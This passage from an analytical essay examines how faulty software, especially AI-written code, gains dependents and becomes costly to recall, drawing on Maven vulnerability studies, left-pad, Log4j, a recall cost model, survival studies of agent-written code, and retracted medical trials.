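Reach matters for security because a flaw in one package may expose everything that uses it. In *Decoding Dependency Risks*, Nachuma, Hossan and colleagues (2025) examined the latest releases on Maven Central, the main public registry for Java, using data from August 2024. Of 635,003 releases, 31.39% directly used something with a known vulnerability, 62.89% were connected to one through up to three levels of transitive dependencies, and 35.04% had neither problem. Searching only two levels would have lowered the transitive figure slightly, to 60.20%, so a short search would have found most of the affected releases.

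Ul Haq, Wang and Allison (2025), in *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central*, looked at about 4.1 million releases, including old ones. About 1% had a known vulnerability of their own, while 46.8% had none of their own but inherited at least one. Counting every release of a dependent separately, vulnerable packages had an average of 17,993 direct dependents and another 142,948 one step further away. The counts varied widely, and 292 of the 1,411 vulnerable packages had no direct dependents.

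However, a program can depend on a package without ever running the faulty part of it. Mir, Keshani and Proksch (2023), in *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation*, traced which functions call which in about three million Maven releases. About 1.1 million had a vulnerable package somewhere among their dependencies, but only 1.2% of those could reach the vulnerable code. Their data are older and their list of flaws is different, so the 62.89% can't be multiplied by 1.2%. Still, most of the releases included in the 62.89% probably never run the vulnerable code.

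The right count for a recall depends on the reason for it. If an AI-written package has one known bad function, tracing the calls to that function could spare most of the package's users any work. If the company no longer trusts the model that wrote the package, any function in it might be bad, and the larger count is the safer starting point. A malicious package may do harm without any program calling it, since npm packages can run scripts on a user's machine during installation.

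### Missing links and dead ones

Any mistake in the dependency graph carries over into all these measures. The most obvious problem is undeclared dependents. *Theory of Code Space* (2026) tests coding agents on artificial programs in which import statements account for only about 67% of the links between parts, so a search of the imports alone would miss about a third. About 17% of the links are calls that a reader can find only by looking inside the functions, and in about 7% one part's output feeds another. The programs are deliberately difficult, so these shares don't estimate what ordinary software looks like.

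Even a complete list of links may not show what each dependent needs, as Hyrum's law suggests. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) provides some direct evidence of this from AI agents. Agents extending a program sometimes edited code that every input passed through, usually to add an error check, and the edited code then rejected valid inputs that other features needed. In the runs with several agents, this explained 15 of the 22 breakages whose cause the researchers could identify. In 14 of those 15, the agent had run its own tests after the edit, but none of them used an input that the code now rejected. The agent could have learned from the code's high reach that it needed to be careful, but not which inputs to test.

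The opposite error is to count links that nobody uses. *A Comprehensive Study of Bloated Dependencies in the Maven Ecosystem* (2020) checked 723,444 links in 9,639 Java packages and found that 75.1% were unnecessary for building or running the software. Most of these were transitive links that Maven had added automatically, but 44% of the links that a package's own developers had declared were also unused. For example, the developers of Apache Ignite, a data-processing system, replaced a logging library with their own logger but left the old library on a module's dependency list.

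Unused links inflate reach and may inflate depth, so a company could put off a recall that would be easy. Checking for use can also go wrong, because some programs choose which code to load only while they run. The researchers allowed for this when they proposed removing unused links from well-known projects. They removed each link and rebuilt the project, and if the build failed, they assumed the program needed the link.

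Most documents and decisions have no dependency graph to correct. Maven and npm can list the links between packages because software needs those links to install or run. A manager can act on an AI-written report without recording that they used it. A company could draw such a graph by hand for a few important documents, but it would have to keep asking people what they had used, and they might not remember.

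In the rounding example, a search would most likely miss the late-payment decisions, because staff make them after reading the invoices. Without them, A appears to have a reach of 5 and a depth of 2, but propagation cost rises from 37% to 39% because the system now appears to have only six parts. The company would think less rested on the rounding function, and it could finish the recall without checking whether it had chased the wrong customers.

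## Why removal costs more with depth and time

A company can know how many things depend on an artifact without knowing what removing it will cost. Forty spreadsheets that someone can regenerate with one click may cost less to fix than one signed contract. Researchers have quantified some of these costs, nearly all in human-written software. Their data support the idea that repairs get slower and more expensive as connections multiply, but they are much weaker evidence of why.

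### Technical debt

Programmers usually discuss the problem in terms of debt. The comparison comes from Cunningham's *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), a short report on building software for investment managers. Shipping the first version of code is like borrowing, because the team gets its product out sooner. Cunningham thought a little debt was fine "so long as it is paid back promptly with a rewrite". The work of the rewrite is the principal, and the interest is the extra time everyone spends in the meantime on code that isn't quite right.

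Cunningham wrote that immature code could work well and satisfy the customer, but that too much of it made a program impossible to master. His own team was small, everyone on it had at least a general knowledge of the whole program, and they had rewritten its mature parts many times. A team that accepts a lot of code from agents and never returns to it could build up this kind of debt even if every test passes.

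Suppose an AI-written module for formatting reports would cost $3,000 to rewrite and wastes $200 of staff time a month. The rewrite would pay for itself in 15 months. If ten other modules come to use it, and each would need $500 of adjustment after the rewrite, the total cost rises to $8,000 and the payback time to 40 months. The fault is like a loan whose principal grows as more modules use the faulty one. Unlike a borrower, though, the company can go years without knowing about the debt.

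### What tight connections cost

*System Design and the Cost of Architectural Complexity* (Sturtevant, 2013) studied eight releases of one software firm's product. Like the early Mozilla browser, the product had a core, a large group of mutually dependent files. Among files of similar internal complexity, core files were expected to need 3.4 times as many bug fixes as peripheral files, which had few connections of any kind.

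Sturtevant also compared each of 178 developers' output across releases, so the result can't simply reflect the firm assigning slower programmers to the core. Developers wrote less code in releases where more of their work was in the core, but the size of the drop is unclear. The regression covering all their work implies that someone working only in the core writes about a third fewer lines than someone who never touches it. The abstract of Sturtevant's thesis puts the possible fall at 50%, and *Modular Architectures Make You Agile in the Long Run* (Sturtevant, 2018), a later magazine column, puts it at 60%. By then Sturtevant was running a company that sells this kind of analysis. Lines of code are also a crude measure, since a careful change to an important file may be short.

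MacCormack and Sturtevant (2016) reported that tightly connected parts also took more defect-related work in two other comparisons of large systems. Security flaws seem to follow the same pattern. In *Exploring the Relationship between Architecture Coupling and Software Vulnerabilities* (2017), Lagerström, Baldwin and colleagues studied 16,268 files in Google's Chrome browser, 290 of which developers had changed to fix vulnerabilities. Every kind of connection was associated with vulnerabilities, but they couldn't separate the effects of direct links, indirect links and loops.

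These studies are about maintaining code rather than removing it. A study of a large drug company comes closer to removal. In *A Methodology for Operationalizing Enterprise IT Architecture and Evaluating its Modifiability*, Lagerström, MacCormack and colleagues (2019) asked the people responsible for the company's software applications how long five operations would take, including replacing an application and shutting it down for good. Among the 77 applications with usable answers, those in the core scored almost one step higher than the others on a six-step scale, where each step roughly doubles the effort. The number of direct links was a weaker predictor, and it added nothing once the researchers knew whether an application was in the core. So a manager who checks only what uses an application directly could badly underestimate the work involved.

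But the answers were estimates, and the researchers averaged them across all five operations, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from removal. They also treated every link between applications as running both ways.

In *The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution*, MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2007) tracked which components developers removed from successive versions of a commercial program. Tightly connected components were more likely to survive into the next version. In the blog post *Empirical evidence for code modularity*, the programmer Swizec calls such components "nearly impossible to kill". But components also survive because they are useful, and useful ones attract connections, so survival rates alone can't show how many the developers would have liked to remove.

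### How long a repair takes to reach everyone

A fault can persist in other projects after the faulty package is repaired, because every project that uses the package has to adopt the repaired version. In *Out of Sight, Still at Risk*, Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2025) measured this delay on Maven Central, the Java registry. For each project, they counted the time from the publication of the vulnerability to the first release free of it, whether the project had updated the dependency or dropped it. They call the vulnerable package level 0. A project that uses it directly is at level 1, a project that uses a level 1 project is at level 2, and so on. The final data covered 132,235 projects and 2,676 vulnerabilities over 19 years.

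| Level | Mean days to fix | Median days to fix | Mean days from last vulnerable release to next release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 215 | 65 | 146 |
| 1 | 429 | 140 | 93 |
| 3 | 792 | 355 | 83 |
| 5 | 1,145 | 676 | 78 |
| 10 | 2,075 | 1,822 | 59 |

The mean time from a flaw's publication to its repair is close to eight months plus six months for each level. At level 3, this gives 26 months, which matches the 792 days in the table. The corresponding rule for the median is six months per level minus three months, but it fails at level 0, where it gives a negative time.

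The rule describes averages much better than it describes individual projects. Its R² is 0.99 because the line was fitted to 11 averages, one for each level. Projects within a level vary widely. At level 5, the middle half took between 296 and 1,541 days.

Przymus and colleagues explain the pattern as short delays that add up, because each level passes the fix on fairly quickly but a deep project has to wait for all the levels beneath it. The last column of the table doesn't fit this explanation. Levels 1 to 10 take 59 to 93 days each, while the fitted line adds about 190 days per level. The single-level means from level 0 to level 10 add up to 915 days, less than half the 2,075 that the study found.

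The time is probably missing because the last column measures roughly the gap between two releases. Suppose a project publishes a new version every 80 days but doesn't adopt a fix until the fifth version after it becomes available. The project stays exposed for 400 days, but the column records only the final 80. An earlier study that Przymus and colleagues cite found that 81.5% of the projects it examined still used outdated dependencies, and that developers saw updating as a boring, low-priority task for their spare time. Much of the delay may therefore come from projects that could have updated and didn't. That would be better for a company planning a recall, because it can make its own teams update promptly but can't hurry other people's releases.

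The levels may also differ in ways unrelated to waiting. Only a flaw in a package with a long chain of dependents can reach level 10, and such packages may be unusual in other ways, such as age.

The researchers removed cases with negative repair times, in which a project had dropped the vulnerable version before anyone published the flaw. This and the removal of releases with out-of-order dates cut the number of projects from 211,369 to 132,235, so the averages leave out some of the projects that updated earliest. The researchers also counted every project with a vulnerable dependency as vulnerable, although Mir and colleagues found that few such projects can reach the faulty code. A team that knows its program never calls the faulty function has little reason to hurry, so some of these long delays probably did no harm.

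Greater depth is clearly associated with longer exposure on Maven, but it is unknown how much of the delay depth itself causes. Przymus and colleagues also did not count hours of work. A project could be exposed for four years and then need only a one-line change.

Having many dependents doesn't seem to slow the original package's maintainers much. *Chasing the Clock* (Rabbi, Champa and colleagues, 2025) started from 1,411 vulnerable Maven libraries and found that more widely used ones tended slightly to take longer to fix (rank correlation 0.13). The paper's conclusion states the reverse, but its statistics and charts point to slower fixes. It measures fix times from the first release containing the flaw, so they also include years when nobody knew about it.

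### left-pad and Log4j

Two well-known incidents make the mechanics easier to see. Both involved code that people wrote.

left-pad was a JavaScript package of 11 lines that added spaces or other characters to the front of a piece of text until it reached a given length. In March 2016 its author, Azer Koçulu, fell out with npm, the company that runs the registry of the same name, over who could use the name of another package. Koçulu withdrew all of his packages, including left-pad. Within minutes npm was seeing hundreds of failures a minute, as other projects tried to install left-pad and couldn't find it.

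The function was trivial to replace, and another programmer published an identical one within about ten minutes. Many installations still failed because the replacement was version 1.0.0, while a package called line-numbers required version 0.0.3. Babel, a widely used programming tool, depended on line-numbers through a chain of other packages, so Babel's users needed the missing version of a package most of them had never heard of. npm restored the original from a backup about two and a half hours after the trouble began.

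Left-pad worked correctly, so its removal wasn't a recall of faulty work. But it shows that a package can be hard to remove even when it is easy to replace, because its dependents also have to be able to use the replacement. npm soon changed its rules so that package authors had to ask its staff to withdraw any version more than a day old, and the staff would refuse if the removal would break other people's installations.

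Everyone agreed that the faulty code in Log4j, a Java library that records what a program is doing, had to be removed. In December 2021 the public learned that an attacker could take over a server by getting Log4j to record text that made it fetch and run the attacker's code. The flaw had been there since 2013, so other software had been coming to depend on the faulty library for eight years before the recall began.

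A repaired version of Log4j was available almost at once. About ten days later, Google researchers counted more than 17,000 affected packages on Maven Central, around 4% of the registry, and only a quarter of them had a fixed version. In an earlier and broader count, more than 80% of the affected packages had the flaw more than one level down in their dependencies, and some had it nine levels down. Java packages usually name one particular version of each package they use, so they don't pick up a repair automatically. A maintainer has to change the version number and publish a new release, and the maintainers of packages that use that one may then have to do the same. The developer of a finished application can often skip the wait by specifying the repaired Log4j directly, but only after discovering that the application contains Log4j.

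The first repair was also incomplete. Log4j's developers issued further versions over the following weeks, and teams that had already updated had to update again. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated the episode, reported that one cabinet department had spent 33,000 hours responding, which is about 16 years of work for one person. Much of that time would have gone into searching, because many organisations had no list of where they used Log4j. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

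### A model of when recall pays

We can put these costs into a small model. It is an illustration, and all the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose a company finds that an AI-written module for converting currencies is wrong in certain cases. Replacing the module costs *r*, and checking and repairing each of its *N* dependents costs *c*. If the company leaves it in place, the errors cost *H* however many things use the module, plus *h* for each dependent. So

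*cost of recall = r + cN*

*cost of leaving it = H + hN*

When *c* is larger than *h*, each new dependent adds more to the cost of recall than to the cost of leaving the module alone. Recall then pays only while

*N < (H − r) / (c − h)*

If *r* is $2,000, *c* is $500, *H* is $50,000 and *h* is $100, the limit is 48,000/400, or 120 dependents. If the module gains 10 dependents a month, recall costs more than it saves after 12 months.

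| Months in use | Dependents | Cost of recall | Cost of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $2,000 | $50,000 |
| 6 | 60 | $32,000 | $56,000 |
| 12 | 120 | $62,000 | $62,000 |
| 24 | 240 | $122,000 | $74,000 |

During the first year, each month a fault goes undetected takes $4,000 off what the company can save by recalling the module. Removing a fault found after three months saves the company $36,000. After two years, leaving the same fault in place costs less than removing it, even though it does more damage by then.

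The result reverses if *h* is at least as large as *c*. Suppose the module leaks customer data, and each program that uses it exposes more customers, so that *h* is $800. If *H* is larger than *r*, recall is worthwhile from the start, and each new dependent adds $300 to the savings. Otherwise, recall may not be worthwhile until the module has a few dependents. Whether bad work becomes permanent therefore depends on whether each new dependent adds more to the repair bill or to the damage. Clumsy but harmless code is likely to stay, but a serious security flaw may be worth removing however widely it has spread, which is how most organisations treated Log4j.

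Depth can matter even though it doesn't appear in the formulas, because the damage continues during the recall. Suppose the errors cost $2,000 a month until the last dependent is repaired, and each level takes a month because it has to wait for the one below. One level then adds $2,000 to the cost of recall and lowers the limit from 120 dependents to 115. Six levels add $12,000 and lower the limit to 90, which the module reaches after nine months.

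*c* itself can also rise over time, because more old invoices need rechecking. But it could fall, for instance if one script can repair every dependent or if AI makes rewriting less work.

The model's least realistic assumption is probably that the company must recall everything or nothing. If 5 of the 240 dependents handle large payments and the rest produce internal charts, the company can repair the 5 and leave the charts alone. It can also forbid new uses of the module, which stops *N* from growing while it decides. Either option makes a late discovery less serious than the table suggests, but the company needs to know which dependents the module has.

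### When other people bear the harm

So far the company has counted all the damage. If some of it falls on customers or the public, and the company considers only its own share *s*, it compares the cost of recall with *s(H + hN)*. For the currency module, its limit becomes

*N < (sH − r) / (c − sh)*

| Company's share of the harm | Dependents at which it stops recalling | Months in use |
|---|---|---|
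| 100% | 120 | 12 |
| 50% | 51 | 5.1 |
| 25% | 22 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 6 | 0.6 |
| 4% | 0 | 0 |

A company that bears a quarter of the harm gives up on recall after about two months, although recall would be better for everyone combined until month 12. At month six, recall would cost the company $32,000 and avoid $56,000 of harm, but only $14,000 of that harm would fall on the company, so it keeps the module. After month 12, keeping the module is also cheaper for everyone combined.

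With the leaking module, the disagreement never disappears. Recall always pays if we count everyone's losses. But a company that bears a quarter of those losses bears only $200 of the harm per dependent, against $500 of repairs, so it stops recalling after 35 dependents, or three and a half months. After two years, a recall would cost $122,000 and prevent $242,000 of harm, of which the company would bear $60,500. This is the case in which known bad work is most likely to stay in place when it shouldn't, even if nobody miscalculates.

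Repair costs can also fall on outsiders, which has the opposite effect and makes a company too willing to recall. Koçulu could withdraw left-pad with almost no trouble to himself, while thousands of strangers dealt with the failures. In the model, suppose the company that bears a quarter of the harm from the currency module pays only the $2,000 to replace it, and the module's users pay for their own repairs. The company will want a recall however old the module is, even after month 12, when the repairs cost more in total than the errors do. If it pays a quarter of the repairs as well as a quarter of the harm, it stops wanting a recall at 105 dependents, or ten and a half months, which is close to the 12-month point where a recall stops being worthwhile overall.

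## What happens to AI-written code after it is merged

Code that a project rewrites after a week has little time to gain dependents. The currency module in the model gained hundreds because the company kept it for two years. Several studies published in 2026 followed AI-written code on GitHub after projects merged it, meaning accepted it into their main version. The studies disagree about whether it lasts longer than human code, but in the two datasets where researchers followed every line for months, most of the agents' lines were still unchanged at the end.

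### The disposable-code hypothesis

GitClear, a company that analyses software projects, examined about 153 million changed lines of code from 2020 to 2023. As AI assistants spread, a growing share of lines lasted less than two weeks before programmers reverted or updated them. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) derives its "disposable code hypothesis" from this finding. The hypothesis is that projects merge agents' code quickly, then change or delete it soon afterwards. If that were true, little AI-written code would last long enough to become load-bearing.

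GitClear's figures can't settle the question. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), GitClear compared the periods before and after GitHub's Copilot assistant because it had no good way to tell AI code from human code. Anything else that changed in those years could also have raised the share. Coding agents leave clearer traces, such as their account names, so researchers can now follow their code separately.

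### How survival analysis works

The method comes from medicine, where researchers use it to measure how long patients live after a treatment. Here it measures how long a line of code lasts before a later commit (a saved set of changes) first alters or deletes it.

Many lines are still unchanged when the study ends. A line that a project merged in July and hadn't touched by December might change in January or never. If researchers dropped all such lines, they would keep only the short-lived ones, but treating the unchanged lines as permanent would exaggerate how long code lasts. Survival analysis instead counts the July line among those that could have changed until the end of December, then removes it from the calculation.

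Researchers usually report the comparison as a hazard ratio. If 10 of every 10,000 untouched human lines change on a certain day, a hazard ratio of 0.8 means that 8 of every 10,000 untouched agent lines change that day. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio above 1 means that agent code changes sooner. The ratio doesn't show how much code survives, because it could be 0.8 whether nearly all the lines eventually change or hardly any do.

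### The main test

Rahman and colleagues used AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by five agents: Copilot, Codex, Cursor, Claude Code and Devin. They chose open-source projects that had received both agent and human pull requests, and followed each line of code from the merged ones until the end of 2025, at least five months after it was added. They left out third-party code and tool-generated files, because projects replace those in bulk. This left 648,959 lines from 2,794 pull requests in 215 projects. Some projects rewrite all their code more often than others, so the researchers compared agent code only with human code in the same project.

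When every pull request counted equally, an agent's line was about 17% less likely than a human's to change at any given time (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93). By the end of the year, later commits had changed 28.0% of agent lines and 34.5% of human lines. When every line counted equally, the hazard ratio was 0.91, but the confidence interval of 0.69 to 1.20 includes 1, so the data are consistent with no difference. Neither result supports the disposable-code hypothesis.

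A company that wants to know how much of its AI-written code will still be there next year needs the figure that gives each line equal weight. Much of the code comes from a few huge contributions, so giving each pull request equal weight describes a typical contribution rather than the bulk of the code.

Agent code had no advantage in the first 14 days, the period GitClear measured (a ratio of 1.01). After day 90, the ratio was 0.65. Nearly all the advantage came from Copilot and Codex, which work on tasks that a developer starts and reviews. Code from Devin, which its maker markets as an autonomous engineer, lasted about as long as human code (0.95). Cursor and Claude Code had too few pull requests for a useful estimate.

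Some of the late advantage may be due to differences in when the code was merged. The median merge date was 18 June 2025 for pull requests from Copilot and the other supervised agents and 9 April for human ones, so "day 100" often fell in a different season for the two groups. When the researchers compared code from the same project and the same month, the ratio for the supervised agents rose to 0.96. But few months had both kinds of code, so this estimate is rough.

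### Who really wrote the code

AIDev labels a pull request as an agent's based on traces such as the account that opened it. A developer can add commits to the same pull request, so the label doesn't prove the agent wrote the code. To audit the labels, Rahman and colleagues read the commits in a random sample of 325 merged agent pull requests. A second person independently checked 100 of them and almost always agreed.

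The audit found that the agent had made every substantive change in 67.1% of the pull requests. The agent and a person had both made some in 21.8%, and a person had made them all in 6.2%. The history of the remaining 4.9% was unclear. The labels were most reliable for Devin. The survival analysis included 16 of the pull requests that turned out to be entirely human, and removing them changed the result only from 0.83 to 0.84. The audit therefore found little sign that mixed authorship had distorted the comparison.

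The human group has a similar problem. In a check of 200 supposedly human pull requests, the researchers estimated that AI had written the code or the description in 5.5% without AIDev detecting it. Automated tools, such as programs that update libraries, had opened another 21%, although they contributed less than 0.2% of the lines. Nobody can detect code that a programmer copied from a chatbot without leaving a trace, and any such code in the human group makes AI-written and human-written code look more alike than they are.

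### How much depends on the counting

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), a follow-up by Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, checks the human group and tests how much the conclusion depends on the researchers' own choices. Devin is the clearest case. The table compares its code with human code from all the projects combined.

| How the researchers counted | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
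|---|---|---|
| Every line equally | 0.90 | 0.43 to 1.89 |
| Every line equally, without one huge pull request | 1.42 | 0.87 to 2.34 |
| Every pull request equally | 1.19 | 0.91 to 1.55 |
| Every block of added lines equally | 1.56 | 1.07 to 2.28 |

One Devin pull request added 36,537 lines to a project called pdfme, which was 41.7% of all the Devin lines in the data. Later commits changed only 4.8% of the lines it added. Devin's code seems to last slightly longer than human code when this pull request is included, but the same calculation without it suggests that Devin's code changes sooner.

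The intervals in the table are wide because lines in a project tend to change together. One commit can alter a thousand lines, and counting them as a thousand separate events makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. The researchers tried 22 ways of comparing Devin's code with human code from all the projects. Fifteen showed Devin's code changing sooner when lines were treated as independent, but only three did after allowing for lines changing together. Shuffling the labels at random also produced three. No method showed a difference when the comparison was within the same project. For the supervised agents, the size of the effect depended on the method, but almost every method showed their code surviving longer.

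Two measurement choices could lead other studies to greatly overstate how much code changes. Some researchers track a line by its line number, so a line that has only moved is counted as changed. When Rahman and colleagues checked this method by hand, only 35.9% of the changes it reported were real. Including third-party and generated files raised the share of human-written lines counted as changed from 25.0% to 46.5%, mostly because of one large bundled file.

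The follow-up, which tracked lines more carefully, found that later commits changed 20.1% of the supervised agents' lines and 21.5% of Devin's. Many of those commits only edited a line. Deletions made up 36% of first changes for the supervised agents and 40% for Devin, which implies that the first change removed only about 7% and 8% of all their lines. These totals matter more for recall than the comparison with human code, because if four-fifths of an agent's code is untouched after five months or more, other work has had time to build on it.

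### Bug fixes

A project might keep agents' code but spend more time repairing it. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed code in 182 active projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Like Rahman and colleagues, they found no clear difference in how soon agent and human lines changed (hazard ratio 1.11, interval 0.85 to 1.45). But agent lines had a 49% higher rate of corrective changes. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines, a difference of about 13 lines per thousand.

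Agent code needed more upkeep, relative to human code, in projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review. This relative upkeep was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges. Skipping review may not be the cause, since projects that skip it may be careless in other ways. The six project characteristics that Xia and Miller considered explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

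Other evidence on bug fixes is mixed. In the first study by Rahman and colleagues, fixes made up a slightly larger share of the commits that changed agent code (35.6%) than of those that changed human code (32.5%). When they applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the result on corrections depended on how they sorted commits by purpose. They also report that Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, found a fix to the same file within 30 days after 3.68% of agent pull requests and 2.34% of human ones.

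How merged code fares also varies by agent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) covers 37,623 pull requests and reports that projects reverted 6.1% of Codex's, about half the rate for people's. According to Rahman and colleagues, the same study found that projects reverted Devin's more often than people's. Each of these studies counts something different, and none shows that agent code in general needs much more repair than people's code, though a modest increase is plausible.

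### Who does the upkeep

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same period, all from 100 popular projects, and followed them until the end of January 2026. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many commits as the human-created files, but the gap then narrowed. Over the whole period, the agents' files received 1,543 commits and the human-created files 1,695, or about 3.0 and 3.3 per file. Commits to the agents' files also changed a smaller part of each file.

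Sawada and colleagues found that people made 83% of the commits to the agents' files. If that is right, cognitive debt is somewhat less worrying, because people who keep editing a file probably know something about how it works. But the study identified committers by account name, so the 83% includes any changes that developers had an agent make and then committed under their own names. The study also left out Codex, because its name doesn't appear on its commits.

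Xia and Miller found that agents made nearly half of the changes to lines that agents had written. They attributed a commit to an agent if it named one as a co-author, and they counted lines instead of commits, so a few large agent commits could raise the share. Rahman and colleagues' follow-up tried several of these ways of attributing and counting changes on one dataset, and people made most of the changes every time. When an agent changed agent-written code, it was almost always code that the same agent had written. A company that stops trusting an agent may therefore find that the agent also made later changes to its own code.

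### How long the faults stay

Even if most code survives, projects could still find and remove its faults. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, tested whether they do, using 302,579 commits that AI assistants had made or co-authored in 6,299 GitHub projects. They ran static analysis tools, which search code for suspicious patterns without running it, on the code before and after each commit. They attributed any new problem on a line the commit had changed to the AI, then checked whether that problem was still in the latest version of the project.

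The tools found 484,366 issues. About 89% were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but may never cause a failure. The share of commits that introduced at least one issue ranged from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Google's Gemini.

Of the 464,900 issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still there. The share hardly depended on age:

| Time since the AI introduced the issue | Issues tracked | Share still present |
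|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The pattern suggests that most issues disappear within weeks and the rest tend to stay, since far fewer old issues would remain if projects removed them at a steady pace. This makes recall harder because the old issues have had the most time to gain dependents. However, the study compared different issues from different projects in the four groups and didn't follow one group through all four ages.

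Some serious faults take a while to fix. Devin added code to Firecrawl, a web-scraping tool, that used an undefined variable, so the program would fail whenever it reached that line. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later. AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they introduced about one and a half times as many security issues as they fixed.

The 22.7% survival rate is approximate. When two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand, 14% were false alarms, and the label for whether an issue had survived was wrong in 15% of cases. Their reported accuracy figures also imply that the software had marked 45 of those 99 issues as surviving, twice the share in the full data. The sample may have been unusual, or a few commits with very many short-lived issues may have lowered the overall share. The software also counts an issue as gone if someone deletes the whole file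 for an unrelated reason.

Liu and colleagues also didn't compare AI code with human code, because unlabelled commits may contain AI code too. So their result can't show whether faults in human-written code would have lasted longer or shorter. Earlier research they cite found that code smells in human-written software often remain for a long time.

### Effects on whole projects

Looking at individual lines can miss damage to a program's overall structure. A study by He and colleagues examined 807 GitHub projects that had adopted the coding tool Cursor. Sawada and colleagues summarise its results as a long-term rise of 30% in static analysis warnings and 41% in code complexity. Xia and Miller add that the projects sped up only temporarily, and that the extra complexity and warnings eventually slowed them down. This pattern is what we would expect from technical debt. But He and colleagues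 identified adopters by signs such as Cursor's settings files, so their study doesn't show which code Cursor wrote.

The effect may depend on a project's size. *GenAI's Hidden Cost* (Niemeyer and Wessel, 2026) examined trends in technical debt across 1,091 open-source Python projects as generative AI spread. In small and medium-sized projects, code debt began to build up faster. In large projects, code debt stayed stable, architectural debt fell faster than before, and design debt rose. Large projects may have stricter reviews, which would fit Xia and Miller's result, but this is a guess. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of AI from those of other changes during the same period.

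### Why people might leave code alone

Code may go unchanged because it is good, because nobody uses it, or because people are afraid to touch it. All three would produce the same hazard ratio, but recall would be much harder in some cases than in others. Unused code can be removed immediately, while code that people avoid may be the hardest to remove, since they may be avoiding it because they don't understand it or because too much relies on it.

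The evidence that AI-written code is good is fairly weak. Rahman and colleagues reasoned that if agents' code survived only because its defects took longer to appear, bug fixes would make up a larger share of its later changes. They found little sign of this, but developers can only fix bugs they have found. The Log4j flaw went undiscovered for eight years, so five months with little sign of extra fixes is weak evidence that the code has no rare or well-hidden faults.

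Some of the code probably survives because of the files it is in. Tests, the code that checks whether a program works, change less often than other code, and they made up 35.6% of the supervised agents' lines but only 24.1% of the human lines. When Rahman and colleagues accounted for tests and each file's history, the agents' advantage shrank by about a quarter. They also tried to predict which files with agent code would change. A simple model based only on a file's size and recent changes did better than models based on the words in the code. Given one file that later changed and one that didn't, it identified the one that changed 78% of the time, compared with 70% for the best of the other models. None of these studies measured how often anyone ran the code.

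Sawada and colleagues suggest that developers may avoid AI code that they find hard to understand. Their data give some evidence against this. The most common commits to agents' files added features (21.8%, compared with 15.1% for human files), so developers were willing to open those files. But they could have added the features without changing the existing lines, or worked around a fault somewhere else, as the web team did with the delivery dates. Researchers could learn more by asking the developers and by recording which parts of the code run.

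### From survival to dependence

All these studies count lines, blocks, files, pull requests or issues, and none counts dependents. Survival shows only how long code has had to gain dependents. If an agent writes two functions on the same day and nobody has changed either a year later, a survival study records the same result for both, even if nothing uses the first and 300 programs use the second.

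Heavily used code may change more often, because its users keep asking for improvements. Xia and Miller made a similar prediction, that agent code would need more upkeep in projects where agents made more of the changes, because it "can become load-bearing" there. They estimated that it needed less upkeep in those projects, but the estimate was too uncertain to be strong evidence, and the share of changes that agents make is a poor proxy for dependence.

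Researchers could run a direct test using the AIDev pull requests. Each month, they would count the code that calls each function added in those pull requests, including both agent-written and human-written functions. They could do a similar count across projects using package registries, but they would first have to work out which packages were mostly written by agents.

*Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 academic and industry sources and found no standard benchmark for technical debt in AI-written code. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to have agents redo old repairs in established projects, then compare how debt builds up from release to release. This should give a cleaner comparison between agents and people, but it won't show how other software comes to depend on the code, because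 no outside users will build on the agents' versions.

The survival data are also going out of date quickly. The AIDev pull requests date from before August 2025, and Xia and Miller's data end in May 2026, before much of the 2026 jump in agents' share of pull requests. Newer agents may write code that needs fewer repairs. But projects may also review agents' code less as the volume grows, and in Xia and Miller's data the projects with less review had more upkeep.

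## Documents and the decisions based on them

When left-pad disappeared from npm, installations failed within minutes. When a journal retracts a paper, however, reviews that used the paper keep their conclusions, guidelines that used the reviews keep their recommendations, and doctors go on following the guidelines. Each document stays the same until the people responsible for it change it, and often nobody tells them that they should.

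Retracted medical trials are the best-measured case. People ran and wrote up these trials, so the findings apply to AI-written documents only by analogy.

### From a trial to a treatment

A systematic review collects the trials of a treatment, and a meta-analysis combines their results into one estimate. Committees that write guidelines for doctors rely on both. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain that begins with a fertility trial. A 2014 review combined it with three others to compare the drugs letrozole and clomiphene. On average, women taking letrozole developed 0.40 fewer dominant follicles (the ones likely to release an egg), a difference that could easily be due to chance. A journal has retracted one of the four trials, and without it the estimate becomes 0.20 more follicles, a difference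 unlikely to be due to chance.

A Canadian guideline from 2019 cites that review and advises doctors not to offer drugs of letrozole's type alone to couples with unexplained infertility, because these drugs are no better than clomiphene. The chain runs from the trial to the review, the guideline and then the treatment a couple receives, so its depth is three. The advice may still be right, since more follicles don't necessarily mean more pregnancies and the committee may have had other evidence, but somebody would have to reopen the question to find out.

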